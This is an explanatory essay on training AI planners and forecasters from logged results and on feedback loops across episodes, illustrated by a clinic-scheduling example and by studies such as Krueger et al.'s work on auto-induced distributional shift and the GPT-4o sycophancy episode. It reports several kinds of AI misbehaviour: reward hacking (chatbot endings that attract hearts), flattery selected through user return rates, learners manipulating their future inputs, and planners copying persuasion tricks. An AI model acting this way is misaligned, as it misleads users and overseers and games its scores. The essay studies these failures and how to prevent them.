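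EAGLET's plans transferred better to other models, perhaps because its planner was trained with two executors. They raised GPT-5's average over three sets of tasks from 84.5 to 88.1, and a small model from another family gained about 10 points on the household tasks. Si, Zhao and colleagues didn't test whether the planner trained with a single executor would have helped these models less.

### A sound plan that nobody can follow

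Suppose a planner proposes that a clinic's reception staff recalculate the whole day's timetable every ten minutes. The mathematics is right. Few clinics could follow the plan, but those that did would save more time than with any other.

| | If staff follow it | If they don't | Share of clinics that can follow it | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New timetable | 12 | 3 | 70% | 9.3 |
| Timetable recalculated every ten minutes | 20 | −2 | 10% | 0.2 |

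Plan quality is a mean over a stated group of executors, so whether this plan is good depends on whom it is for. It is nearly worthless for outpatient clinics in general, but it may be the best one available for a clinic with scheduling software and a spare member of staff. If the manager told the planner that she had two receptionists and a paper diary, the failure was foreseeable and the plan was at fault. If she said that she had the software, and the supplier went bankrupt in week two, the plan was good and failed because of bad luck.

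Being easy to follow is part of a plan's quality, so a planner that writes clearer instructions should get credit for the better execution that results. Si, Zhao and colleagues compare plans for "followability" as well as correctness.

The boundary between plan and execution is partly a matter of judgement. Clear instructions and a false warning of an inspection both make reception staff more likely to keep to the timetable, and their effects look the same in the results. Nobody can tell them apart by using a lottery, a second clinic or a correction for flu, so somebody has to read the plan and decide which ways of getting people to follow it deserve credit.

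## Training on logged results of past plans

Developers can train a planner on results without carrying out any of its own plans. They can use *logged data*, which are records of past plans and their results that other people or systems produced before the planner's training began. For example, many clinics have already tried to shorten their waiting times, and some kept records.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes the general method. The model trains on a fixed set of data, collected once, and is used only after training ends. In ordinary, or "online", reinforcement learning, the latest version of the model keeps acting and learning from the results.

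The simplest version for plans applies the same update rule to a plan someone else wrote, using the plan's recorded result as the score. Suppose a consultant wrote a plan in 2019, and the clinic that used it cut its average wait by 12 minutes. The planner being trained can't change that result by anything it writes, so it has no stake in execution, just as with an advance score, even though the score is a real result.

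If the developers instead train the planner on scores predicted by an evaluator fitted to the records, the text of a new plan affects its predicted score but still can't affect any recorded result.

### What the records can teach about persuasion

The consultants who wrote the recorded plans wanted clinics to adopt them, so a planner that learns from their work may copy their sales techniques along with their timetables. If some consultants used the false warning of an inspection, their plans will have better recorded results, and training will favour the warning even though the planner has never dealt with a receptionist.

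Records also tend to leave out plans that nobody adopted. Suppose consultants propose equal numbers of good plans, which cut waits by 12 minutes, and weak plans, which cut them by 4. Half of each kind open with a success story, and managers adopt everything except the weak plans without one. Two-thirds of the plans on record then have a story, compared with half of the proposals, so a planner that imitates the records will include a story two-thirds of the time. If the developers weight each plan by the minutes it cut, the share falls to (12 + 4) / (12 + 12 + 4), or 57%.

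An evaluator fitted to the same records would make the opposite mistake. Plans with a story cut waits by 8 minutes on average, and plans without one cut them by 12, so the evaluator would give plans lower scores for including a story, even though the stories had no effect on waiting times.

### When the worse plan has the better record

Suppose 200 clinics each tried one of two plans and either met their waiting-time target or didn't. Half the clinics are hard cases, with too few staff for their patients, and half are easy. Consultants mostly gave plan A to the hard clinics and plan B to the easy ones.

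| | Hard clinics | Easy clinics | All clinics on record | Equal mix of clinics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 40 of 80 (50%) | 18 of 20 (90%) | 58% | 70% |
| Plan B | 8 of 20 (40%) | 64 of 80 (80%) | 72% | 60% |

Plan A does better at both easy and hard clinics, but plan B has the better overall record because it was used mostly at easy ones. A planner trained on the raw results would learn to write plan B. Statisticians call the difficulty of the clinic a *confounder* because it affected both the choice of plan and the result.

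A lottery would have prevented this, but nobody can hold one for choices already made. The developers can correct the raw figures only if someone recorded which clinics were hard. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) point out that no statistical test can confirm that a dataset includes every confounder, so someone who knows the field has to judge whether anything important is missing.

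### Reweighting and predicting results

One correction gives a record more weight the less likely consultants were to choose its plan for that kind of clinic. Consultants gave plan A to 80% of hard clinics and 20% of easy ones, so each success with plan A counts 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 times at a hard clinic and 1 / 0.2 = 5 times at an easy one. The 40 successes at hard clinics count as 50 and the 18 at easy clinics as 90, for a total of 140 out of 200, or 70%, which is the correct success rate. The correction by adoption probability uses the same division, but here past consultants made the choices.

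Reweighting assumes that every plan had some chance of being chosen at every kind of clinic. A new plan had no such chance, so there are no records to weight. Even a reworded version of an old plan counts as new, because two long documents are almost never identical. The developers would have to group plans by their main measures, and would then learn nothing about the effect of the wording.

The other obvious approach is to fit a model that predicts the result of any plan at any clinic. This gives an answer for new plans too, but the answer may be wrong. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011) combines the two approaches by using reweighted records to correct the model's predictions:

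estimate = average prediction + average of [(result − prediction) / probability of the plan]

The second average covers all 200 clinics, counting those that used a different plan as zero. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that plan A succeeds 60% of the time everywhere. The 80 hard clinics had 8 fewer successes than predicted, which contributes −8 / 0.8 = −10. The 20 easy clinics had 6 more than predicted, which contributes 6 / 0.2 = 30. The correction is therefore 20 / 200, or 10 percentage points, which raises the estimate from 60% to 70%.

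The estimate is also 70% if the predictions are right but the developers wrongly assume that consultants chose each plan half the time. It is called *doubly robust* because it is right on average if either the predictions or the probabilities are right. With a new plan, however, no clinic has a result to compare with the prediction, so the correction is zero and the estimate is just the prediction.

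### Staying close to the records

As with any evaluator, training moves the planner towards plans that the evaluator overrates. Logged data make this worse. *Optimality Inductive Biases and Agnostic Guidelines for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that the data stay fixed as the learner's behaviour changes, so the gap between the logged behaviour and the learner's can grow without limit.

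Researchers often respond with *pessimism*. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes methods that keep the learner close to the recorded behaviour, and others that score each action at the low end of what it might be worth. *Efficient Robotic Manipulation Through Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning and Goal-Aware State Information* (2021) mentions subtracting a penalty when a prediction is uncertain.

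For example, an evaluator might predict that the new timetable would cut 9 minutes, give or take 1, and that letting nurses treat minor cases would cut 14 minutes, give or take 8. Subtracting the uncertainty leaves 8 and 6, so training favours the timetable. If the nurses' plan would in fact cut 14 minutes, the clinic misses a further 5-minute cut by being cautious.

Pessimism assumes that some good enough plan resembles those on record, which may be false when the best plan is new. It also needs an evaluator that can detect when a plan is unfamiliar. If a plan matches dozens of past timetables except for one instruction for reception to register patients late, the evaluator may be wrongly confident about it because the rest looks familiar.

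### Asking for a good result

A language model can also learn from a log in which each plan carries its result as a label, such as "cut the wait by 12 minutes". After training, the developers ask for a plan with a high label. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, show that with unlimited data this amounts to imitating the records with different weights:

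chance of writing a plan = share of records × (chance of the requested result with that plan / chance of it overall)

A model trained with this method can learn to write poor plans that succeeded by luck. Suppose a good plan makes up 10% of the records and succeeds 90% of the time, while a poor plan makes up the other 90% and succeeds 10% of the time. Successes with each plan then make up 9% of all records, so a model asked for a successful plan will write each one half the time. Its plans will succeed 50% of the time, compared with 90% if it always wrote the good plan.

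Asking for too large a result can also favour gambles. If one plan always cuts 10 minutes and another cuts 20 minutes one time in ten and nothing the rest of the time, a request for a 20-minute cut always gets the second plan, which cuts only 2 minutes on average.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that the method comes close to the best behaviour if luck plays almost no part, the requested result is set at the right level, and the log contains enough cases that achieved that result. The last condition fails when the developers ask for a better result than any on record, which is when they most need a new plan. The method also can't, in general, combine the good first half of one record with the good second half of another. In one of the paper's examples, the number of records needed grows about tenfold for every two steps added to the task.

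### Treatment policies from intensive-care records

Gottesman and colleagues studied a model that learned from real records when nobody could try out its advice. They used data on 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a dangerous response to infection. Every four hours, the model recommended one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. Training rewarded it if the patient survived and penalized it if the patient died.

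The policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors had treated nearly all such patients aggressively, and many had died anyway, so the records contained almost no evidence of how badly untreated patients would do. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) also describes a learned policy that recommended less aggressive treatment for severe sepsis.

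Gottesman and colleagues then tried to estimate from the records how well a learned policy would do. Reweighting could use only patients whose doctors had made every choice the policy would have made, an average of 25 out of 3,855 test patients. These patients had stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour periods, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice matched every choice for only 167 patients. A clinic plan with ten measures poses the same problem because few past plans will include all ten.

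In one of the reweighted comparisons, the policy of never giving either treatment appeared to beat all the others, including the doctors' own. Its estimate counted only patients who had received no treatment, and they had been less ill to begin with. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) warns of the same error and therefore uses no such estimates.

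Estimating the learned policy's value with a predictive model was no safer. The model's estimate was about 70, on a scale where the doctors' policy was worth about 30 and a policy with no deaths would be worth about 50. A doubly robust estimate was also higher for the learned policy than for the doctors', but it included some of the model's overestimation. The learned policy's advantage disappeared when Gottesman and colleagues used reweighting without the model.

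They advise considering only treatments that doctors have often given to similar patients, and policies that stay close to what doctors already do. Records can then show which existing choices worked best and help doctors imitate their best colleagues, but records can't reveal an excellent treatment that nobody has tried. For a planner, logged results are therefore a better guide to choosing among familiar measures than to inventing new ones.

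### Forecasters trained on events that have already happened

Forecasting avoids most of these problems. Once an election is over, developers can score any forecast of it, including one that nobody made at the time. A clinic's record, by contrast, shows only the result of the plan that was carried out.

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter language model on 5,120 past events. The model read news from before a cutoff date and gave a probability, and training rewarded it using a proper scoring rule based on what had happened. On 293 questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, its Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179. A model from the same family about seven times as large scored 0.211 without this training. The trained model could not influence the events it forecast, and it had no reader to persuade.

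The main danger is that the model sees the answer during training. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, let a model search the web while it trained on 2,113 resolved questions from Polymarket, a betting site. To prevent leaks, they blocked certain websites, removed text dated after each question's cutoff, and had another language model check what was left. On 265 later questions, the trained model scored 0.254 (lower is better), just ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256, but answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Training more clearly improved how well the model's confidence matched the facts and how often it submitted an answer, which rose from 79% to nearly 100%.

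*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes another risk. Models trained for long enough on outcomes may drift towards forecasts near 0% or 100%, a sign that their forecasts no longer reflect the evidence. Stopping training early is one way to prevent this.

### Learning from old advertisements and experiments

Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on ad text, which is closer to a plan. The model suggests other versions of an ad that an advertiser has written, and the advertiser chooses which ones to run. The training data came from ads that had run with several different texts but the same image and target audience, which removed some of the most obvious confounders. An evaluator learned from these comparisons which text would attract more clicks.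 The model then trained on the evaluator's scores, with penalties for long ads and for moving too far from its original style.

In a ten-week trial, 34,849 advertisers received either this model or one trained to imitate curated ads. The new model raised the share of views that led to a click from about 3.1% to 3.3%. Advertisers who had it also created 18.5% more versions of their ads, which Jiang and colleagues interpret as greater willingness to use its suggestions. The model had learned from texts that advertisers had chosen to run and readers had clicked on. Its training never rewarded it for having its suggestions chosen, but it apparently became more persuasive to advertisers as well.

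Direct imitation has done worse on longer tasks. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) describes a model trained on 65,235 recorded actions from 44 highly profitable attempts at running a business in a benchmark. The model got better at predicting the recorded text but did worse than the reference attempt in all 24 tests. In 17 of them it stopped early because of faults such as badly formed commands, so the result is weak evidence of its business judgement.

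*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* gives the closest test of a planner. The planner proposed changes to how other language models are trained, and the researchers had records of 300 experiments. On one group of tasks, the untrained planner's average proposal worsened the target model by 7.9 points (thousandths of a bit per byte, a measure of prediction error). Training the planner to imitate the recorded proposals increased the harm to 12.2 points, and training it to imitate only the successful ones increased it to 23.0. When the untrained planner was given the same records in its prompt, its average proposal improved the target model by 4.0 points.

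The researchers had more success when another language model, the evaluator, used the records to predict the gain from each new proposal, and the planner trained on those predictions. With a fixed set of 200 records, the average gain was 14.8 points. But with a fixed set of 100, the predictions got worse as the planner's proposals changed. The evaluator picked the better of two proposals 72% of the time early in training but only 37% by the end, which is worse than guessing. It had overrated one kind of change for a type of model called NanoChat, and NanoChat's share of the planner's training proposals rose from 30% to 79%.

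To correct this, the researchers paused training three times, carried out some of the planner's most highly rated proposals and gave the results to the evaluator. NanoChat's share then fell to 8%. The average gain rose from 14.8 to 17.1 points with the same total of 200 experiments. When they carried out randomly chosen proposals instead, the average gain was only 10.8 points, so most of the benefit came from checking the plans that the evaluator was most likely to have overrated.

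### When the planner's own results enter the log

Those checks also meant that training was no longer offline, because results from the planner's own proposals now affected its later scores. This may do little harm when a computer runs and measures the experiments, but at a clinic it would again give the planner a stake in how its plans are carried out.

The same thing happens more slowly after deployment. Suppose 100 clinics adopt plans written by a planner that learned only from consultants' plans. If the developers add the results to the log and train the next version on it, something the first version wrote can raise a score used to train the second. If the first version copied false inspection warnings from consultants, the new log will contain more of them, along with the better results they produced. The effects of repeated deployment and retraining depend on how the versions are connected.

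Jiang and colleagues suggest training their model online, on the results of its own ads, so that it can discover new styles. They also suggest weighting clicks by how likely advertisers are to choose each text, which would directly reward the model for having its suggestions adopted.

Live training carries less of this risk for forecasts that nobody acts on. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that makes forecasts each evening about events due to resolve the next day, then trains on the answers. Over five days, it dropped about 36% of the questions because it couldn't find answers in time. The forecaster can't make an event resolve late, so it can't use this rule to avoid bad scores the way Composer did when its developers dropped invalid commands.

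Clinic developers could keep training offline by recording who wrote each plan and leaving out the plans the planner wrote. They would then lose the results most likely to expose the planner's mistakes. Authorship labels would also miss some of the planner's influence once consultants started borrowing from its plans.

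## Feedback that reaches the planner across episodes

A plan can change the tasks its planner gets later. Once a clinic has carried out January's plan, the clinic may be easier or harder to improve in February. This affects the planner's later scores even if its developers score every plan in advance and treat each one as a separate episode.

Suppose a clinic's administrator scores one plan a month, before the clinic carries it out. In January the planner can propose a better timetable, which scores 7, or sending patients with complicated conditions to another hospital, which scores 6. If the clinic sends those patients away, the remaining ones are easier to schedule, and the planner's later plans score 9 each instead of 7.

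Myopic training favours the timetable because January's update uses only January's score. But suppose the developers try two versions of the planner at two similar clinics for six months and keep the one with the higher average. The version that proposed the timetable averages 7. The version that sent patients away scores 6 in January and 9 in each of the next five months, for an average of 8.5, so the developers keep it. It won only because its clinic carried out the January plan. Choosing between versions this way therefore rewards the planner for the effects of carrying out its plans, even though none of the individual updates do.

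### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied this problem with small learning programs. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is the paper's term for a change that a learner's earlier outputs cause in its future inputs. The main example is a news recommender that developers judge by how well it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by making better predictions, or by changing its readers until their clicks are easier to predict.

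Such shifts aren't always bad. A system that warns drivers of collisions is meant to prevent crashes, and doing so changes its future data.

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behaviour *present* if the behaviour would improve the learner's performance. The incentive is *revealed* to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* if not. It is *pursued* if the learner behaves that way.

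At the clinic, sending complicated patients away raises later scores, so the incentive to do it is present from the start. Myopic training hides this incentive, and choosing versions by their six-month averages reveals it. Even then, the planner won't send patients away if no version ever proposes it.

Hiding an incentive doesn't forbid the behaviour it would encourage. For example, a recommender with no incentive to change its readers' interests can still change them, and has no incentive to preserve them. Krueger and colleagues often prefer having no incentive either way, since people sometimes change their minds for good reasons.

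### Guessing badly to make later guesses easier

Krueger and colleagues built two very simple tasks, called unit tests, to find out which training methods reveal such incentives. In the first, the learner guesses two numbers at every step. Both numbers come from bell curves centred on 0, so the best guess for each is 0. But if the learner guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly 0 at the next step.

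If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, a guess just above 0.5 raises the expected squared error by about 0.25 now and lowers it by 1 at the next step. A learner passes the test if it keeps guessing close to 0.

Ordinary gradient training passed the test because each update depends only on the current error. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners side by side. After a set number of steps, it replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, learners often moved towards the bad guess that made later targets easier, even though each learner still trained only on its current error.

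### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

In the second test, the learner repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on this choice and its previous one.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| **Defected last time** | −0.5 | −1 |
| **Cooperated last time** | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1. A learner that always cooperates therefore earns 0 per round, while one that always defects earns −0.5. The discount factor is zero, so a properly myopic learner defects and passes the test.

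Learners trained by a policy gradient method almost always passed. Adding population-based training led many to cooperate instead, especially in larger populations and with shorter intervals. A population of 1,000 is more likely than one of 10 to include a learner that happens to cooperate a lot, and shorter intervals give the program more chances to copy it.

Population-based training caused cooperation even when it copied learners after every step, so it can't have been comparing their results over longer periods. Krueger and colleagues suggest a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so it is already receiving the benefit. A learner that switches to defecting earns 0.5 once and then −0.5 per round, less than the 0 per round that steady cooperators earn.

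To check this explanation, they replaced population-based training with an outer program that adjusted learners to maximise their total reward over the interval. The learners cooperated only when the interval was longer than one step. Selection can therefore reveal the incentive either by rewarding long-run results or by picking learners that are benefiting from their own past behaviour.

Q-learning sometimes failed even without selection among learners. Here, it estimated the value of each action by averaging the past rewards for that action. If the learner's previous moves were evenly mixed, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5. But a learner tends to repeat its moves, so most of its rewards for cooperating are 0 and most of its rewards for defecting are −0.5. The two estimates can therefore become nearly equal.

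This happened in 10 of 30 runs, and in those 10 the learner mostly cooperated. The failures depended on an artificial start, with one false memory of a bad result from defecting and a first round that assumed previous cooperation. Without that start, the learner always came to defect. But the failures persisted when the researchers extended the runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000.

Clinic developers could make the same mistake if they averaged the scores for each type of plan. A planner that often sends complicated patients away will mostly work at clinics with easy patients. Its plans to send away still more patients will then score well partly because earlier plans had already sent complicated patients away.

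### A simulated news site

The third experiment simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step, a reader visited the site, the recommender chose the top article, and the reader clicked on an article according to their interests. Readers of that type then became more interested in the topic of the top article, and visited more or less often depending on how much the article interested them.

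The recommender was a small neural network that learned to predict clicks. Krueger and colleagues trained 20 of these networks at once, each on its own copy of the site. They ran 20 trials with population-based training, which copied the most accurate networks every 10 steps, and 20 trials without it.

Population-based training made the recommenders more accurate and helped them improve faster. It also sped up changes in the mix of readers and in their interests, and the interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, a site's readers were typically all of one type.

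A better recommender might change its readers more just because it is better, so the researchers also compared networks with the same accuracy. Population-based training changed readers less than ordinary training did when accuracy was below 60%, and more when it was above. Krueger and colleagues take this to mean that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive. If that holds for planners, a test on a weak planner could miss the problem.

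The experiment shows that selection can increase how much recommendations change a site's readers. It doesn't show how strongly real recommenders change their readers, because the researchers built the site so that recommendations would have this effect. The result also depended on starting with a roughly even mix of readers, and on that mix changing faster than individual interests.

### Moving learners between environments

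Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called *context swapping*. It starts each learner in its own copy of the environment and moves every learner to the next copy after each step. If a learner makes its current environment easier, the next learner in that copy gets the benefit.

For the six-month comparison, the developers could use seven planner versions and seven similar clinics, and move every version to a new clinic each month. Suppose version 1 sends complicated patients away from its first clinic and every other plan is a timetable. Version 1 then averages (6 + 5 × 7) / 6, or about 6.8. Five of the other versions each spend one month at the easier clinic and average about 7.3. With this rotation, sending patients away lowers a version's chance of winning. The developers need more clinics than months so that no version returns to a clinic it has changed before they choose a winner.

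In the unit tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen in ordinary training. It worked less well for small populations with short intervals, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. With context swapping, no Q-learning run ended up mostly cooperating.

The method didn't noticeably reduce the changes to readers in the news experiment, and it slowed learning without population-based training. The researchers think it is unsuitable for the news site because the copies of the site become less alike over time, so the best recommendation in one may be wrong in another. Clinics also differ, though a planner that reads a description of each clinic might adapt better than these small networks. The method also assumes that the environments don't affect each other, but a patient sent away by one clinic may turn up at another.

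### Choosing between planner versions

Developers can select by results without using population-based training. They save several *checkpoints*, copies of a model from different points in training, and release one of them. They also choose learning rates, instructions and the weights of different scores. If they base these choices on waiting times six months after release, they favour whatever lowered the recorded waits, including late registration and sending patients away. This can happen even if every update used MONA, just as refitting an evaluator on the planner's results can bring back a trick that each advance score left out.

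A company that compares two candidates twice a year applies much weaker selection than a program that copies learners every few steps. But a single choice can still have a large effect if the candidates already behave differently, as in the example where the candidate that scored 8.5 was chosen over the one that scored 7.

The developers could instead compare versions on a fixed set of past clinic descriptions, with an evaluator scoring the plans in advance. No version could then make its own test easier. The developers would still want long-run results to find harm that the evaluator had missed. If one version has better long-run results, they should find out why before choosing it.

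They could also assign each new request to a version at random, which works somewhat like context swapping. Ordinary product tests usually assign each *user* to one version for the whole test, so a version keeps any benefit it gets from changing its users.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) describe a similar feedback loop in forecasting in *Performative Prediction*. In their example, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They call a prediction *performative* when it influences the outcome it predicts.

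Let L(a, b) be the average error of model b on the data that arise when people use model a. A *performatively stable* model s is the best model for the data that it produces itself, so for every other model b,

L(s, s) ≤ L(s, b)

A *performatively optimal* model o has the lowest error once its effect on the data is included, so for every other model b,

L(o, o) ≤ L(b, b)

Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. The same arithmetic applies to a clinic whose staff try harder after an encouraging forecast. Suppose that when the forecast chance of the clinic meeting its target is r, the true chance is 0.6 + 0.2r.

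| | Forecast | True chance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The stable forecast is accurate, but the optimal forecast overstates the probability of success. Overstating it makes success more likely and therefore easier to predict, and this gain outweighs the loss in accuracy.

If the developers start with a forecast of 70% and repeatedly retrain on the latest results, the forecast moves to 74%, then 74.8%, and settles at 75%. Retraining treats each batch of data as fixed, much as a myopic update treats the clinic as fixed. If the developers instead try out many forecasters and keep the one with the lowest error in use, they will end up with a forecast near 83%, and will have selected the forecaster for its influence on the staff.

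Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining leads to a stable model if the error function curves upwards strongly enough and small changes to the model cause only small changes in the data. Otherwise, retraining may never settle. They also give conditions under which stable and optimal models are close together, but training large neural networks doesn't generally meet those conditions.

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, warn that stable models can be far from optimal, and develop methods for reaching the optimum directly. This makes sense if people want lower error. Krueger and colleagues want a news recommender to avoid its optimum, because reaching it may involve changing the readers.

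A stable model can still cause harm. The bank's forecast can be accurate because its own interest rates pushed borrowers into default. Retraining would leave the model unchanged because its forecast already matches the outcomes, even though the bank never rewarded it for causing defaults.

### Deployed models that learn from users

Some researchers want deployed models to keep learning by default. *Position* (2026) argues that a deployed system that receives rewards but doesn't learn from them will indefinitely perform worse than it could. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes updating a model with data collected while people use it.

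Cursor already does something similar with Composer. Jackson and colleagues describe how the company collects billions of tokens (pieces of text) from users' interactions, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model and checks it on a set of tests. The cycle takes about five hours. In a test with users, 2.28% more of the model's edits stayed in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

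Users usually respond to an edit within an hour, so the rewards cover only its early effects. But an edit that stays in a program becomes part of Composer's later tasks. An edit is more likely to stay if it is good or if other code has come to depend on it. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work for hours before a user judges the complete result, so more of a model's effects on its own work would count towards its reward.

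They also argue that real users make cheating easier to catch, because people trying to get work done will notice when a model isn't helping. This worked for Composer's broken commands, but the argument is weaker when users like the harmful behaviour.

Meta's developers have optimised chatbots for how much people use them. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of a model that plays characters in Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The developers trained each new generation partly on conversations with earlier ones, then compared new models with a baseline in seven-day randomised trials on users. Seven of the eight models released after the public launch increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

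The main reward came from trained annotators who compared replies, so users' behaviour over the week didn't directly determine each reply's score. The trials measured that behaviour afterwards and found that users engaged more with the new models. They don't show whether the models were more enjoyable or had made people more dependent on them.

Developers can also use a long-run result to choose a short-run reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared several reactions that users can leave on a message from the Meta AI chatbot. They chose the heart emoji partly because it best predicted whether new users would still be active in their second week. Users whose share of messages with a heart was ten percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of staying.

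Researchers trained a model to predict when users would react to a chatbot's response with a heart, and used its predictions as part of the chatbot's reward. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, giving hearts a small weight in the reward increased them by 9.7%, and a larger weight increased them by 28%. The larger weight also reduced the chatbot's helpfulness scores more. When the researchers optimized too strongly for hearts, the chatbot began adding endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!", which attracted hearts without improving the answer. The study doesn't show that the extra hearts made more users stay.

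### A ChatGPT version that users came back to

The clearest case of choosing a version by its effect on users is the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that OpenAI's engineers made many candidates and tested a handful on users. Four employees said that one candidate, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI released HH even though the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it flattered users and was too eager to keep them talking.

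Users soon complained about the flattery, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) confirms that the company gave positive user test results more weight than its expert testers' doubts. It also says that the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward, which probably made the flattery worse.

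Selection by return visits was therefore only one cause of the flattery. Training probably produced much of it, and a version that had it then did better in the user tests. A planner that flattered the clinic manager could be selected in the same way if its developers chose the version she consulted most often.

*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first explanation for the model's sycophancy, that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Looking at longer-term effects could help the company notice harm. But if it rewarded or selected models by how often people returned months later, models that made people dependent would have an even greater advantage.

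### Measuring changes in users

None of these companies reported testing whether its model had changed what users later asked for. OpenAI noticed that many more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, but gave no figures and didn't establish why.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, looked for such changes in WildChat, a collection of a year's conversations between 167,062 people and ChatGPT's models through another website. They measured the variety of ideas in users' messages, focusing on morality, politics and religion. They then checked whether the trend in variety turned downwards when the website switched to a newer version of a model.

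It did at all three switches Qiu and colleagues could study. Overall, however, variety in these subjects fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users and allowed for other differences, all six estimates linked updates to less variety, but only two were statistically significant.

The researchers call this early evidence because something else may have changed at about the same time as the models. The evidence also doesn't show that training rewarded any model for narrowing people's ideas, since a model can change its users without any incentive to do so.

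Developers of a clinic planner could test more directly whether it changes the tasks it later faces. They could randomly assign clinics to two versions of the planner for six months, then have a third planner that had worked at none of the clinics write the next plan for each. If the third planner's plans scored higher in one group, the version used there had probably made those clinics easier to plan for. The developers would then have to find out whether that version had solved the clinics' problems or sent the difficult patients elsewhere.
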